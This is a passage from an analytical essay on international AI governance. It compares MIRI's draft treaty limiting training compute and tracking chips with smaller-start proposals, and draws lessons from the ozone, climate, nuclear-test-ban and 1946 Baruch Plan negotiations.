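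Scher and colleagues give several examples of how partial measures could fall short. AI systems improve through both more computing power and better algorithms, so limiting only one lets progress continue through the other. Tracking only newly made chips leaves existing ones available for a secret project. Voluntary chip registration would not satisfy anyone, since the United States and China would each assume the other was hiding some.

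They also think the necessary powers become harder to create with time. Chips spread to more places, and governments that grasp the military value of AI may build hidden facilities. Once a developer has trained a model that is dangerous to run, governments have to control its use as well as training, which requires much more intrusive monitoring. Since nobody can reliably predict when dangerous abilities will appear, postponed powers may come too late.

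MIRI's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, opposes starting small most strongly. A footnote mentions that states might prefer smaller first steps that keep open the option of a shutdown later, but MIRI advises against them because it considers the situation "already clearly out-of-hand".

The answer depends on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is. MIRI holds that if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods, catastrophe is the most likely outcome. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38 percent of respondents who had published at leading AI conferences gave at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at every task. That share is high but falls far short of agreement with MIRI. Scher and colleagues answer that a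 10 percent chance of extinction would be reason enough to stop.

### What MIRI's agency would do from the start

The draft treaty would create an International Superintelligence Agency. All member states would sit in a conference that sets policy and the budget. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members would form an executive council, which would supervise a technical secretariat. The secretariat would start with seven divisions, including ones for tracking chips, verifying how owners use them, and controlling research.

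The treaty's purpose is to prevent superintelligence, which it defines as any AI with enough cognitive ability to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Since nobody can test for that safely, the working limits use the number of calculations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) that go into training a model:

| Calculations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 | Developers need no approval |
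| Between 10^22 and 10^24 | States report the run in advance; the agency may monitor, pause or refuse it |
| Above 10^24 | States must ban the run |
| Above 10^23, for further training of an existing model | States must ban the run |

The ban would have covered some models that were already public. One was DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, which took about 3 × 10^24 calculations to train.

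The agency would enforce these limits by controlling chips. States would have 120 days after the treaty took effect to find every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would move these clusters into declared facilities and give the agency a register of them. Inspectors, cameras and measurements of power use would show whether anyone was using the chips for forbidden training. Owners would have to switch off any chips whose use the agency could not verify. The agency would also monitor chip factories, and any factory it could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

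The 16-chip limit follows from the training limits. Sixteen H100s can perform about 1.58 × 10^16 calculations per second at full speed, so they need roughly a week to reach 10^22 calculations and two years to reach 10^24. Someone using the largest permitted unmonitored cluster could therefore break the ban only very slowly.

Better algorithms would undo this protection. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of calculations needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. After two years, a ninth of the calculations would be enough, so the same 16 chips could do in 81 days what used to take two years. The agency would therefore also have power over research. It would sort work that advances frontier AI, or that makes the treaty harder to verify, into controlled and banned categories. To check compliance, it could interview researchers, monitor where they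 work, and place auditors inside high-risk organisations.

If the agency had credible information about a hidden project, a majority of the council could order a challenge inspection, and the state concerned would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. In an emergency, the director-general could tighten the limits at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. As a last resort, the treaty would authorise states to sabotage or destroy facilities that were building superintelligence, including in countries that had never joined.

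An agency that starts with full powers would have a capacity problem too, because it could hardly use those powers in its first months without preparation. The 120 days start when the treaty enters into force. Before then, a preparatory commission would have to recruit and train the inspectors, test the cameras and work out how to tell permitted uses of a chip from forbidden ones.

### How MIRI changed the plan

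Scher and colleagues' November 2025 version keeps most of the limits but replaces the agency. At first, only the United States and China sit on the executive council, and each can veto any decision. A Coalition Technical Body coordinates the work, while the two governments do much of the verification with their own intelligence services. A training run of between 10^22 and 10^24 calculations needs written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Under the earlier draft, a run would normally have counted as approved if the agency did not respond within 30 days.

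This solves part of the capacity problem, because the intelligence services already exist. It also makes the limits harder to weaken, because either government can now refuse to raise the training thresholds. In the earlier draft, a simple majority of the 15 council members could have raised them, much as the newcomers in the five-state example could vote down the founders' rule. But other countries must rely on two rivals for most of their assurance, and the two can deadlock. A challenge inspection of an American or Chinese facility, for example, would need the consent of the country under suspicion.

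MIRI also became more willing to describe intermediate steps. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), published in May, concedes that states are unlikely to "leap directly to this draft Agreement from a standing start". In its proposed path, the United States and China first promise not to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, begin tracking chips at home and start research on verification. Next, they set up secure channels between senior officials and notify each other of large training runs. They then negotiate limits and jointly test ways to verify them before the full agreement begins. The 2025 paper calls its version of this path a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) published the agreement again in July, under the same title, in the proceedings of the IASEAI conference, and still stated that the political will for it does not exist.

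MIRI's position on the first few years is now fairly close to Robinson's. Both would start with a limited deal between the United States and China, while Chesterman and Hall would start elsewhere. Unlike the other three, MIRI insists on a fixed end goal, with a detailed text ready for when governments become frightened enough to sign it.

### What would change minds

To persuade their opponents, supporters of a small start would have to show that small bodies gain serious powers later, and quickly enough. They cite the IAEA most often, so its early record matters a great deal to their case. They would also have to explain why the United States and China would eventually accept rules that others had written. A coalition might have some leverage if it included the countries that supply the chip industry. MIRI notes that a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines used to produce most AI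 chips. Using that leverage would invite retaliation, and Chesterman and Hall do not propose it.

Members could address the worry about false reassurance by writing the next step into the founding text. They might fix a date for a vote on inspection powers, or agree on a trigger, a preset condition that starts a duty or a power. The most obvious trigger, a measured AI capability, could be met only once the dangerous model exists, because, as Scher and colleagues point out, nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before its developers train it. A trigger based on planned computing power would give earlier warning but miss dangers that come from better algorithms.

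Supporters of full powers would have to show that the leading states would sign. The United States proposed an international authority with sweeping powers over atomic energy in 1946, and the plan failed. Supporters would also have to persuade people who think catastrophe much less likely than MIRI does that full powers are worth the drawbacks. Scher and colleagues acknowledge these drawbacks, which include lost benefits from better AI, the surrender of the American lead, possible leaks of secrets during inspections, and losses to industry and financial markets.

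Finally, they would have to show that verification works between countries that distrust each other. In a small trial, American and Chinese inspectors could each monitor one data centre in the other's country while its operators secretly attempted some forbidden training runs. The organisers could record how many runs the inspectors caught and how much confidential information they learned. Scher and colleagues list pilot verification projects, using satellite data or public sources, among the things governments could fund now. An agency of 70 people could probably run one.

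## Does shared scientific assessment lead to agreements?

A small inspection trial would give American and Chinese officials the same facts about what inspectors can detect. Supporters of assessing first expect such shared facts to bring agreements within reach. The Carnegie Endowment makes a strong version of this claim, calling a common baseline of scientific understanding "a precondition for international cooperation" on advanced AI.

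Governments jointly assessed the science on the ozone layer, climate change and nuclear tests, and later signed treaties on all three. The sequence alone doesn't prove much, because governments that want to cooperate are also more likely to pay for a joint study. Better evidence comes from what scientists still didn't know when governments signed, and what else had changed by then.

### Ozone: limits before proof

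Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs much of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans, refrigerators and foams, would drift up and release chlorine that destroys ozone. In March 1977 UNEP brought experts from governments and other organisations to Washington to agree on what to study.

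The text they adopted, which the organisation reissued as UNEP's *World Plan of Action on the Ozone Layer* (1981), is mostly a list of research tasks and sets no limits on anyone. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) would monitor ozone and improve the computer models, the WHO would collect skin cancer statistics, and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization would study effects on plants and animals. UNEP would coordinate, but countries would do a large share of the work themselves and pay for that share. The experts also wanted data on CFC production and better methods for comparing the costs and benefits of controls.

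They largely trusted the models' prediction that continued CFC emissions at 1973 levels or above were "a matter of concern". But they admitted to "many known gaps" in their knowledge, thought there might be unrecognised factors, and said it was highly uncertain how small increases in ultraviolet light would affect living things.

The Coordinating Committee on the Ozone Layer, which oversaw the research, first met in November 1977 (Munn 1978, *First Meeting of the UNEP Coordinating Committee on the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*). According to UNEP's record, eleven countries took part in a session in Paris two years later, along with UN agencies, a council of scientific unions and an industry group, the Chemical Manufacturers Association. UNEP's short history describes progress in this period as slow.

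Some governments acted without waiting for the committee. The United States, Canada, Norway and Sweden began phasing out CFCs in most spray cans, according to *Plan of Action on the Ozone Layer*, an account by NOAA, the US ocean and atmosphere agency. In 1980 the European Community agreed not to expand its capacity to make the two main CFCs and called for a 30 percent cut in their use in spray cans by 1982. These limits came before any treaty and before anyone had measured a long-term loss of ozone.

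In October 1981 the committee prepared an assessment for the lawyers and technical experts who were about to start drafting an ozone convention. UNEP's *An Environmental Assessment of Ozone Layer Depletion and Its Impact* (1981) says the "ultimate test" of the theory would be detecting long-term changes in the world's ozone. The drafting went ahead although the theory had not yet passed that test. Representatives of 28 countries agreed on the Vienna Convention on 22 March 1985, weeks before British scientists published their discovery of a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, as Kuthunur notes in a history for History.com. Under the convention, governments would cooperate on research, monitor the ozone layer and CFC production, and share information (Türkiye's Directorate of Climate Change, *Vienna Convention*), but they did not have to make any cuts.

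The ozone hole surprised scientists, whose models had not predicted it. Some blamed chlorine from CFCs, while others suspected unusual air movements or solar activity. They were still arguing on 16 September 1987, when governments signed the Montreal Protocol and agreed to halve their production and consumption of the main CFCs by 1999. Research aircraft were flying through the hole that month, but the expedition's scientists released their first results, which pointed to chlorine, about two weeks after the signing. An international panel confirmed the link to CFCs in March 1988. Governments had therefore agreed to both the Vienna Convention and the Montreal Protocol before anyone had settled the cause of the hole.

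Two standard histories disagree about what science contributed. Richard Benedick, who led the American delegation, wrote in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that the negotiators deliberately did not discuss the ozone hole, which was still unexplained. He presents the protocol as a precaution that governments took based on a theory. He regards scientific progress as indispensable to it, along with American leadership and scientists willing to work closely with diplomats.

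In *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), Edward Parson gives less credit to the scientific findings themselves. Diplomats had known the main claims for years and had stayed deadlocked. In his account, the claims began to change behaviour only once they had the backing of authoritative assessments, above all an international one published in early 1986. After that, governments could less easily pick the experts who suited them. If Benedick is right, a new body should support research and keep scientists close to the negotiators, but who signs the assessment and whether rival governments accept it as fair matter more if Parson is right.

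Parson also stresses what happened after 1987. The protocol required governments to review its limits at least every four years using expert assessments, so the experts now had to answer a definite question, whether the cuts were enough. The first assessment, in 1989, found that only a complete phase-out would be enough. In London in June 1990, governments agreed to stop making the main CFCs by 2000, with ten extra years for developing countries. They also created a fund to cover those countries' additional costs. It had $160 million for its first three years, and would get up to $80 million more if China and India joined.

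London is the best evidence that assessment can lead to agreement, since governments tightened the rules within about a year of the experts' answer. But the chemical industry had changed too. DuPont, which made roughly a quarter of the world's CFCs, had promised in March 1988 to phase them out as substitutes became available. Engineers from companies that used CFCs also sat on the technology panels, where they shared what they had learned about replacing the chemicals. Tighter rules gave firms a reason to look for more substitutes, which made it easier to tighten the rules again. Parson reports that use of the chemicals fell by nearly 95 percent within ten years. A scientific panel alone would not have achieved that, and without the fund, China and India might have stayed out.

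In *The Montreal Protocol*, Schaefer cites a US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimate that without the protocol there might have been 280 million more cases of skin cancer in the United States alone.

### Climate: a framework in four years, few limits in twenty-seven

In 1985, the year of the Vienna Convention, climate scientists meeting in Villach, Austria, reached an international consensus that the world would probably warm more in the first half of the twenty-first century than ever before in human history. Mostafa Tolba, UNEP's director, wanted to follow his success on ozone with a climate convention.

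Agrawala (1997), in *Explaining the Evolution of the IPCC Structure and Process*, thinks the evidence was good enough for at least a bare framework treaty on climate. He judges that climate science in 1985 was probably no weaker than ozone science was at the time of the Vienna Convention, and probably much stronger than acid rain science was when states signed a convention on that problem in 1979. But no group of influential governments already wanted a climate treaty. Serious cuts in emissions could mean restructuring the energy industry, on which most economies depend. The experts at Villach came mostly from rich countries and attended as private individuals, so their conclusions did not commit any government.

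The first attempt at a permanent climate assessment failed. In 1986 UNEP, the WMO and the International Council of Scientific Unions appointed an advisory group of six scientists. The group had no money and no specific list of questions, and it didn't have to report to any government. One observer compared its members to private consultants for the heads of the three organisations. Workshops held in its name proposed a limit on warming of 0.1°C per decade. But policymakers had little idea what the group was doing, and it held its last meeting in 1990.

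Meanwhile, American officials were arguing over how to answer Tolba. The Department of Energy objected that government officials had not prepared the Villach report. The White House thought the evidence inconclusive and the remedies expensive. The EPA and the State Department favoured a convention but wanted governments to help resolve the scientific disputes first. The agencies compromised by proposing an intergovernmental assessment, whose members would be states rather than individual scientists. The Department of Energy got its official experts, the White House gained time, and the State Department and the EPA improved the chances of a later convention. The United States had the most expertise in the field and was the UN's largest funder, so its proposal carried weight. The IPCC held its first session in November 1988.

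The United States probably wanted control as well as time. According to *Origin and Design* (2022), a chapter in a book about the IPCC edited by Kari De Pryck and Mike Hulme, an American chaired the working group on responses to climate change, and the US government reportedly used the position to argue that its existing policies were effective and that nothing more was urgent. A literature review published by Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, similarly reports that the IPCC's purpose was to "reassert governmental control" over the scientific process.

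However, governments did not manage to keep the science quiet. In 1990, the working group on climate science warned that if emissions continued as usual, the world would probably warm faster over the next century than at any time in the past 10,000 years. By most accounts, Agrawala writes, this warning did much to start the negotiations that produced the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change in June 1992. Scientists could not yet show that human activity had caused the warming they had measured. The working groups on impacts and responses had been much less persuasive than the science group, partly because their conclusions depended on value judgements. Governments promised to avoid dangerous climate change but accepted no binding limits on emissions.

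In its second assessment, completed in 1995, the IPCC found "a discernible human influence on climate". Tim Wirth, the chief American negotiator, responded that it was time to "put the science behind us" and commit to a binding treaty. Under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, industrialised countries agreed to cut their emissions to about 5 percent below 1990 levels on average by 2008–2012. The American Institute of Physics' *International Cooperation* calls the protocol a modest first attempt. It set no limits for developing countries, and the United States never ratified it. The Paris Agreement of 2015 includes nearly every country, but each one chooses its own target and has no legal duty to meet it. By 2015, annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels were more than 50 percent higher than in 1990.

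### Did studying the climate replace acting on it?

Critics can make a fair case from this history. One of the governments that created the IPCC did so partly to buy time, and the Paris Agreement came 27 years after the IPCC's first session. During those years, scientists became far more certain and emissions kept rising.

The reply is that governments were not about to impose limits in 1988, so the IPCC could not have replaced them. It may even have brought limits closer by drawing more governments in. The number of countries attending from outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, rose from 14 at the first plenary session to 98 at the 1995 session that released the second assessment. Many of these countries had shown little interest in the subject before. The IPCC did this with fewer than eight professionals running the secretariat and the three working groups. In 1989 it paid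 about $254,000 for 85 trips by experts from developing countries.

The IPCC also did some of the diplomats' work. In 1988 governments had no political forum for negotiating on climate, so they used the IPCC's working group on responses to discuss what a convention might contain. Jean Ripert, the French diplomat who chaired the treaty negotiations until 1993, told Agrawala that this preliminary work saved the negotiators time, and that the convention would "definitely not" have been possible without the IPCC. Agrawala treats Ripert as a disinterested witness because he was not a scientist. But Ripert had led an IPCC committee on developing countries before the negotiations, and Agrawala had also worked for the IPCC, so both men knew the process well and had some reason to think it mattered.

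To show that assessment delayed limits, critics would need to identify a time when enough governments were ready for limits but held back because a report was unfinished. Agrawala describes something milder, delays of months in a process that took decades. In 1994 the negotiators' chairman, Raúl Estrada-Oyuela, complained that the IPCC had postponed a workshop on the convention's objectives from April to October, too late for a meeting in August. The IPCC later began producing short technical papers in about six months, using material that governments had already approved.

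The larger obstacle was cost. In July 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that would seriously harm the American economy or set limits for rich countries but not for developing ones. A more certain scientific report would not have answered either objection. The critics are probably right about the White House's motives in the 1980s, but they have not shown that the assessment delayed limits.

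### Nuclear tests: could anyone cheat?

Negotiators on nuclear testing needed scientists to answer a narrower question: could a state break a ban without anyone noticing? National experts had not been reliable on this. In September 1957 the United States carried out Rainier, the first underground explosion to contain all its radioactive products, with a force equal to 1,700 tonnes of TNT. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American weapons programme, announced that instruments had detected the explosion no more than 400 km away. After other scientists protested, the Commission raised the figure to 3,700 km. In *The GSE Story*, Console (2025) gives this episode as an example of how poor the technical discussion had become.

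President Eisenhower proposed a joint study with the Soviet Union. Experts from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958 for the Conference of Experts. They agreed that instruments could readily detect nuclear tests in the atmosphere and the oceans. If a state buried a test deep enough to keep the debris in, instruments could detect it only by its seismic waves, which can look like those from an earthquake.

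The experts designed a network to tell explosions and earthquakes apart. It would have 160 to 170 control posts on land, each with about ten seismic sensors. They expected it to correctly identify 90 percent of earthquakes at least as strong as a 5-kiloton explosion. Inspectors would have to visit the sites of the other 10 percent. The Soviet experts thought this would mean 20 visits a year, and the Americans thought 100.

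Talks on a complete ban opened ten weeks after the conference ended, and the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain suspended their tests. American weapons scientists led by Edward Teller then published studies of how a state could muffle or hide underground explosions. *Unfinished Business*, a history published by the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), describes the studies as a deliberate attempt to undermine the talks. Eisenhower's officials could not rebut them, and in 1960 the United States offered to ban only the tests that it could check from a distance. The talks soon collapsed, and testing resumed in 1961. The treaty that the three governments signed in 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space but allowed them underground, and nobody ever built the 170 control posts.

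Governments had banned almost exactly the tests that experts said they could detect. Two other factors could also explain the treaty, so this match is weaker evidence for the influence of assessment than it appears. The public was protesting mainly about radioactive fallout, which came from tests above ground. Weapons laboratories could also continue testing underground, as the United States had already done 67 times between September 1961 and the end of 1962. Of the available bans, the partial one therefore required governments to give up the least and was the easiest to check.

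### The scientists who prepared a treaty for twenty years

Experts continued to meet in Geneva from time to time after 1963. After a meeting in July 1973, the Swedish researchers Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson decided that occasional meetings would never lead to anything concrete. With Swedish backing, the Geneva disarmament conference created a permanent Group of Scientific Experts on 22 July 1976. It asked the group to specify a worldwide monitoring system, including seismic stations, data links and analysis centres.

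VERTIC's *Defining a Group of Scientific Experts for Disarmament Verification* (2017), a briefing by a London non-profit, notes that governments had little or no appetite for a complete test ban at the time. The group had no power to negotiate one either. It had met for 32 formal sessions by August 1991, according to its progress report to the Conference on Disarmament (1991), and between sessions its members' institutes organised three large trials:

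| Trial | What the group tested |
|---|---|
| 1984 | Stations sent short measurements, such as the arrival time and strength of each signal, mainly over the links that weather services used |
| 1991 | Stations also sent full recordings over faster links, and up to four centres, in Australia, the Soviet Union, Sweden and the United States, analysed the data |
| 1995–2000 | A single prototype centre in Virginia collected and analysed data continuously, with more than 50 countries taking part |

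In the late 1970s, analysts read measurements off the seismic recordings by eye and sent them by telex. By 1991 stations were exchanging about 3 megabytes a day. They mostly recorded natural earthquakes, so the group could practise on real events without anybody testing a bomb.

Negotiations on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty began in January 1994 and were still under way when the third trial started a year later. The trial plan had 58 primary and 93 auxiliary seismic stations, and the treaty adopted in 1996 lists 50 and 120. NORSAR (1996), a Norwegian seismic research centre, judged seismic monitoring the most advanced of the treaty's four detection methods and gave the group much of the credit. Negotiators modelled the networks for detecting sound waves in air, sound waves in water and radioactive particles on the seismic network. The handover from Virginia to the test-ban organisation's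 centre in Vienna took place on 20 February 2000 (North and Stead, *The GSETT-3 Experiment and the Prototype International Data Center*). Many of the experts went on to work there or to represent their governments. The treaty has still not entered into force.

The group did not get governments to negotiate. UNIDIR attributes the talks to years of public campaigning and calls the treaty an unmistakable product of security thinking after the Cold War. But the group's work meant that once governments wanted a treaty, they didn't have to spend years working out how to monitor it. VERTIC reports Dahlman's conclusion that scientists can do such preparatory work even when no government has promised to negotiate. Both had an interest in that conclusion, since VERTIC was exploring a similar group for nuclear disarmament and Dahlman had chaired the original. The trials and the treaty text do support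 it, though.

Later evidence suggests that governments had exaggerated the technical problem, at least for the tests that took place. After the Cold War, researchers compared NORSAR's recordings with American and Soviet test records and found that NORSAR had detected every test, according to PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo. This doesn't prove that the network would have caught a country cheating on a ban, because neither country had much reason to muffle its explosions while underground testing was legal.

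### What differed between the cases

The dates below begin with the year organised joint assessment started: 1977 for ozone, 1988 for climate, 1958 for the partial test ban and 1976 for the comprehensive one.

| Agreement | Years since assessment began | Important question still open |
|---|---|---|
| Vienna Convention, 1985 | 8 | Was the ozone layer already thinning? |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | 10 | What caused the Antarctic hole? |
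| London amendments, 1990 | 13 | How soon could substitutes replace every use of CFCs? |
| Climate framework convention, 1992 | 4 | Had human activity caused the warming so far? |
| Kyoto Protocol, 1997 | 9 | How much would a given amount of carbon dioxide warm the world? |
| Paris Agreement, 2015 | 27 | How quickly would the ice sheets melt? |
| Partial test ban, 1963 | 5 | Could a state hide underground tests? |
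| Comprehensive test ban, 1996 | 20 | Could a state hide very small tests? |

None of these agreements required settled science. All of them came after some shared account of the facts, but that account could be thin. The 1958 experts produced theirs in less than eight weeks.

The time taken to reach an agreement is also a poor guide to its success. Governments reached a climate convention in half the time they took to reach the Vienna Convention, and the Kyoto and Montreal protocols took almost the same time as each other. The ozone and climate agreements differ instead in how far their limits reached and whether governments later tightened them. UNEP's *Action on Ozone* counts five revisions that strengthened the ozone treaties in about a decade.

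Cost explains much of the difference between the ozone and climate agreements. CFCs were useful but minor products, while fossil fuels supplied most of the world's energy. A few chemical companies made most of the CFCs, and the largest could expect to sell the substitutes. Billions of people burned fossil fuels, and oil and coal producers had no comparable replacement to sell in the 1990s. Agrawala concludes that powerful governments and industries influence the outcome more than the quality of the assessment does.

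The nuclear powers were few, and they too signed when they had alternatives. In 1963 they could move their tests underground. By 1996 the most experienced of them could maintain their weapons with computer simulations and data from earlier explosions. India had carried out only one test by then and refused to sign.

Where governments could accept limits, assessment helped most when it answered a question negotiators had asked. The ozone panels of 1989 had to judge whether the agreed cuts were enough, and the seismologists had to specify a monitoring system. The IPCC had a harder job because, although its scientists could show that warming was a serious danger, negotiators mainly disagreed about who should cut emissions, by how much, and who should pay.

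Advanced AI is a mixed case by these measures. As with CFCs, few companies develop the most capable models. But as with fossil fuels, strict limits could be very expensive and the companies have no obvious substitute to sell. A broad yearly survey, like the one the UN's scientific panel on AI is to write, would inform governments about the danger without settling who should give up what. A narrower study could examine whether inspectors can tell a forbidden training run from a permitted use of the same chips, which is much closer to the question the seismologists answered. Two governments could commission such a study before agreeing on any limits.

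### Evidence that could settle the question

Eight agreements on three subjects are too few to separate the effect of assessment from that of cost. They are also a biased sample, because all of them followed an assessment and ended in a treaty. Researchers would need a longer list that includes major assessments that led to no treaty and treaties that governments signed without an assessment. They could then compare problems with similar costs and numbers of producers to see whether those with an authoritative assessment reached binding limits more often or sooner.

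Archives could help with individual cases. If the 1986 ozone assessment changed minds, records should show governments revising their positions soon afterwards, including those whose companies had no substitutes ready. If industry drove the change, each government should have moved when its own manufacturers did. The six-member climate group and the IPCC are also worth comparing, because they worked from similar science in the same few years. Governments ignored the six-member group, which they did not control, and negotiated with the help of the IPCC, which they did. This fits Parson's view that findings need an authoritative sponsor. But by then the hot American summer of 1988 and the success on ozone had also drawn attention to climate. Franz, in *The Development of an International Agenda*, counts extreme weather and the ozone agreement among the causes of the new interest.

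In the case of AI, researchers could collect the evidence as events happen. Before a major assessment appears, they could ask officials in several dozen governments to record privately which limits they would accept and what finding would change their minds. They could then brief a randomly chosen half of the officials on the assessment in detail and question everyone again a few months later. If the briefed officials changed their views only on measures that required little sacrifice from their countries, assessment would seem to have little influence on the measures that matter most. The experiment could measure changes in officials' views within a year, but learning whether those changes lasted through a negotiation would take much longer.

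## Could full powers be agreed at the outset? The atomic energy plan of 1946

In 1946 governments could go straight to the question of how to control atomic bombs. They didn't need a scientific panel to establish the danger, because the United States had destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki with atomic bombs the previous August. In January the UN General Assembly created the UN Atomic Energy Commission, made up of the eleven states on the Security Council plus Canada, and asked it for proposals. The American proposal would have put an international authority in charge of the world's uranium, the most dangerous nuclear plants and, eventually, all research on atomic explosives. It is the closest precedent for a full-powers body like the one in MIRI's draft treaty.

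### Why inspection alone looked too weak

The proposal grew out of a study for the US State Department. A committee under Dean Acheson, the department's second-ranking official, gave the work to five consultants: three business executives, the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, and David Lilienthal, chairman of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), better known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report, set out the plan the consultants had agreed on after seven weeks.

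The consultants first tried to design an inspection system. Like most people, they assumed that governments would ban atomic bombs and that inspectors would check whether anyone was making them. They gave up on this partly for technical reasons. Most of the steps are the same whether a country wants nuclear power or bombs. It mines uranium, refines it and produces material that can sustain a chain reaction, so inspectors would have to work out what each operator intended. They would have to watch every stage from the mine to the weapon, and know as much about each plant as the people running it. The consultants cited one estimate that a single uranium enrichment plant would need 300 inspectors.

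Inspectors would also fall behind the technology. An agency that only policed other people's work would learn about new methods late, and its inspectors could not search for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of. The consultants doubted that good scientists would want such a dreary job, which they compared to enforcing Prohibition. Large numbers of foreigners with special privileges would be questioning factory managers, scientists and perhaps students, and every question would imply that the host government might be lying. Suspicion of its rivals would also give each country a reason to start a secret programme.

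Their remedy was to take the dangerous work out of national hands. An Atomic Development Authority would own or lease all useful deposits of uranium and thorium, and run the mines, the refineries, the enrichment plants and the reactors that made plutonium. Inspection would still matter, but it would be much easier, because any uranium mine not run by the Authority would be a violation, and inspectors would not have to find out whether its ore was going to peaceful uses. The Authority's geologists would know where to look because they would be surveying for ore anyway, and its laboratories would keep its knowledge up to date.

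Governments and companies could still do the safer work under licence, such as making medical tracers and running small research reactors and some power stations. The power stations would use "denatured" fuel, which the Authority would treat to make it hard to turn into a bomb. The consultants thought that a country diverting the fuel from one such station might need two or three years to produce a few weapons.

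Denaturing was the weakest technical part of the plan. According to the State Department's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), General Leslie Groves, the wartime head of the bomb project, gathered leading scientists within two weeks of the report's release to examine how much safety denaturing offered. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call it a highly speculative idea that history has not borne out. An authority founded on this plan might have licensed reactors that were less safe than it believed, although the consultants wanted it to keep re-examining which work was safe and which was dangerous.

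### What Baruch changed

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to represent the United States on the commission. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for the consultants. His speech of 14 June 1946, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), kept the Authority but allowed it to manage dangerous activities without owning them. Zaidi and Dafoe read this as shifting mining and refining towards private industry.

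Baruch's most important additions concerned punishment. He wanted the treaty to fix penalties in advance for offences such as possessing a bomb, seizing one of the Authority's plants or obstructing its work. The consultants had relied more on early warning, expecting that an illegal mine or a seized plant would alert other states in time to respond. Baruch thought people would have no faith in a treaty without sanctions. The permanent members of the Security Council could veto any punishment, and he insisted that none of them should be able to use the veto to protect a violator. He argued that there would be no time for long debates, because once the Authority had built plants around the world, a country that seized one might have a bomb within 12 months.

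Acheson and the journalist Walter Lippmann thought the demand was pointless. If a great power broke the treaty, the others would decide for themselves whether to go to war, and a veto in the Security Council would not stop them. They were probably right about that extreme case, but the veto also gave the Soviet Union some protection against lesser measures in an organisation dominated by the United States and its allies. The Soviet physicist D. V. Skobeltsyn, who advised his country's delegation, expected any controlling organisation to be "in reality, probably… American". Zaidi and Dafoe point out that Baruch had also stressed the veto so much in public that he may have left himself little room to compromise on it.

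### What each side would give up, and when

The General Assembly had asked the commission to work in stages, so that each success would create confidence for the next. Baruch wanted the Authority's charter to fix the stages or say how to move between them, but he offered no timetable. The consultants insisted only that control of raw materials come first, because all further progress depended on it. They left most of the remaining order to diplomats, since they thought it might decide whether governments accepted the plan but would not affect whether the plan worked.

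| Step | The United States would | The Soviet Union would |
|---|---|---|
| Survey and control of raw materials | Share its knowledge of uranium and place its supplies under the Authority | Admit foreign surveyors and reveal uranium deposits about which Washington knew little |
| Control of plants | Transfer its working plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford to the Authority's control | Give up independent control of any such plants, existing or future |
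| Release of information, in instalments alongside the other steps | Explain some theory during the talks, production methods when the Authority needed them, and bomb design last | Share its own knowledge in each field as the Authority began work there |
| End of bomb production and disposal of stocks | Stop making bombs and dispose of existing ones after controls and penalties were working | Remain without bombs |

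The Americans could fairly say that they were offering more, because they had bombs and working plants and were prepared to give up both. Acheson's committee thought that even the theory they would disclose during the talks might save a well-equipped rival as much as a year out of five. But the United States could keep making bombs until late in the process. To reassure Americans, the consultants noted that if the plan broke down during the transition, the United States would still be in "a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons". The Soviet Union had reason to fear that same outcome.

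Henry Wallace, the US Secretary of Commerce, said that the Soviet Union had only two cards to play: American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium. The plan asked it to show both immediately, after which the United States would decide whether to continue the game. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto". The Soviet press's first detailed attack on the proposal, in *Pravda*, also focused on the plan's stages.

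The order of steps matters even when both governments mean well. Suppose a plan has four steps, with a one-in-five chance of collapse between each step and the next. The chance of reaching the last step is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 percent. Under the American order, the Soviet Union would certainly reveal its uranium, but there would be only a roughly even chance that the United States would give up its bombs. If the United States gave up its bombs first and the uranium survey came last, the Americans would face the same odds.

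Smaller, matched concessions would have only partly reduced this risk. The United States could have dismantled its bombs a few at a time and built new ones if the deal collapsed, but the Soviet Union could not have taken back a map of its mines and plants once it had handed one over. The map would also have served as a list of targets, and some American generals favoured using force to keep the Soviet Union from getting a bomb.

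### Gromyko reverses the order

On 19 June, five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed the reverse order, with a ban on atomic weapons coming first. *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, a press report from that week, describes a treaty under which governments would outlaw the production and use of atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks within three months. Within six months they would pass laws with severe penalties for violations.

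Gromyko dealt with control in a separate document, *Proposal concerning the organization of the work of the Commission* (1946). One committee would organise the exchange of scientific information and another would make sure that states complied with the agreement. The Security Council would oversee both, and its permanent members would keep their vetoes.

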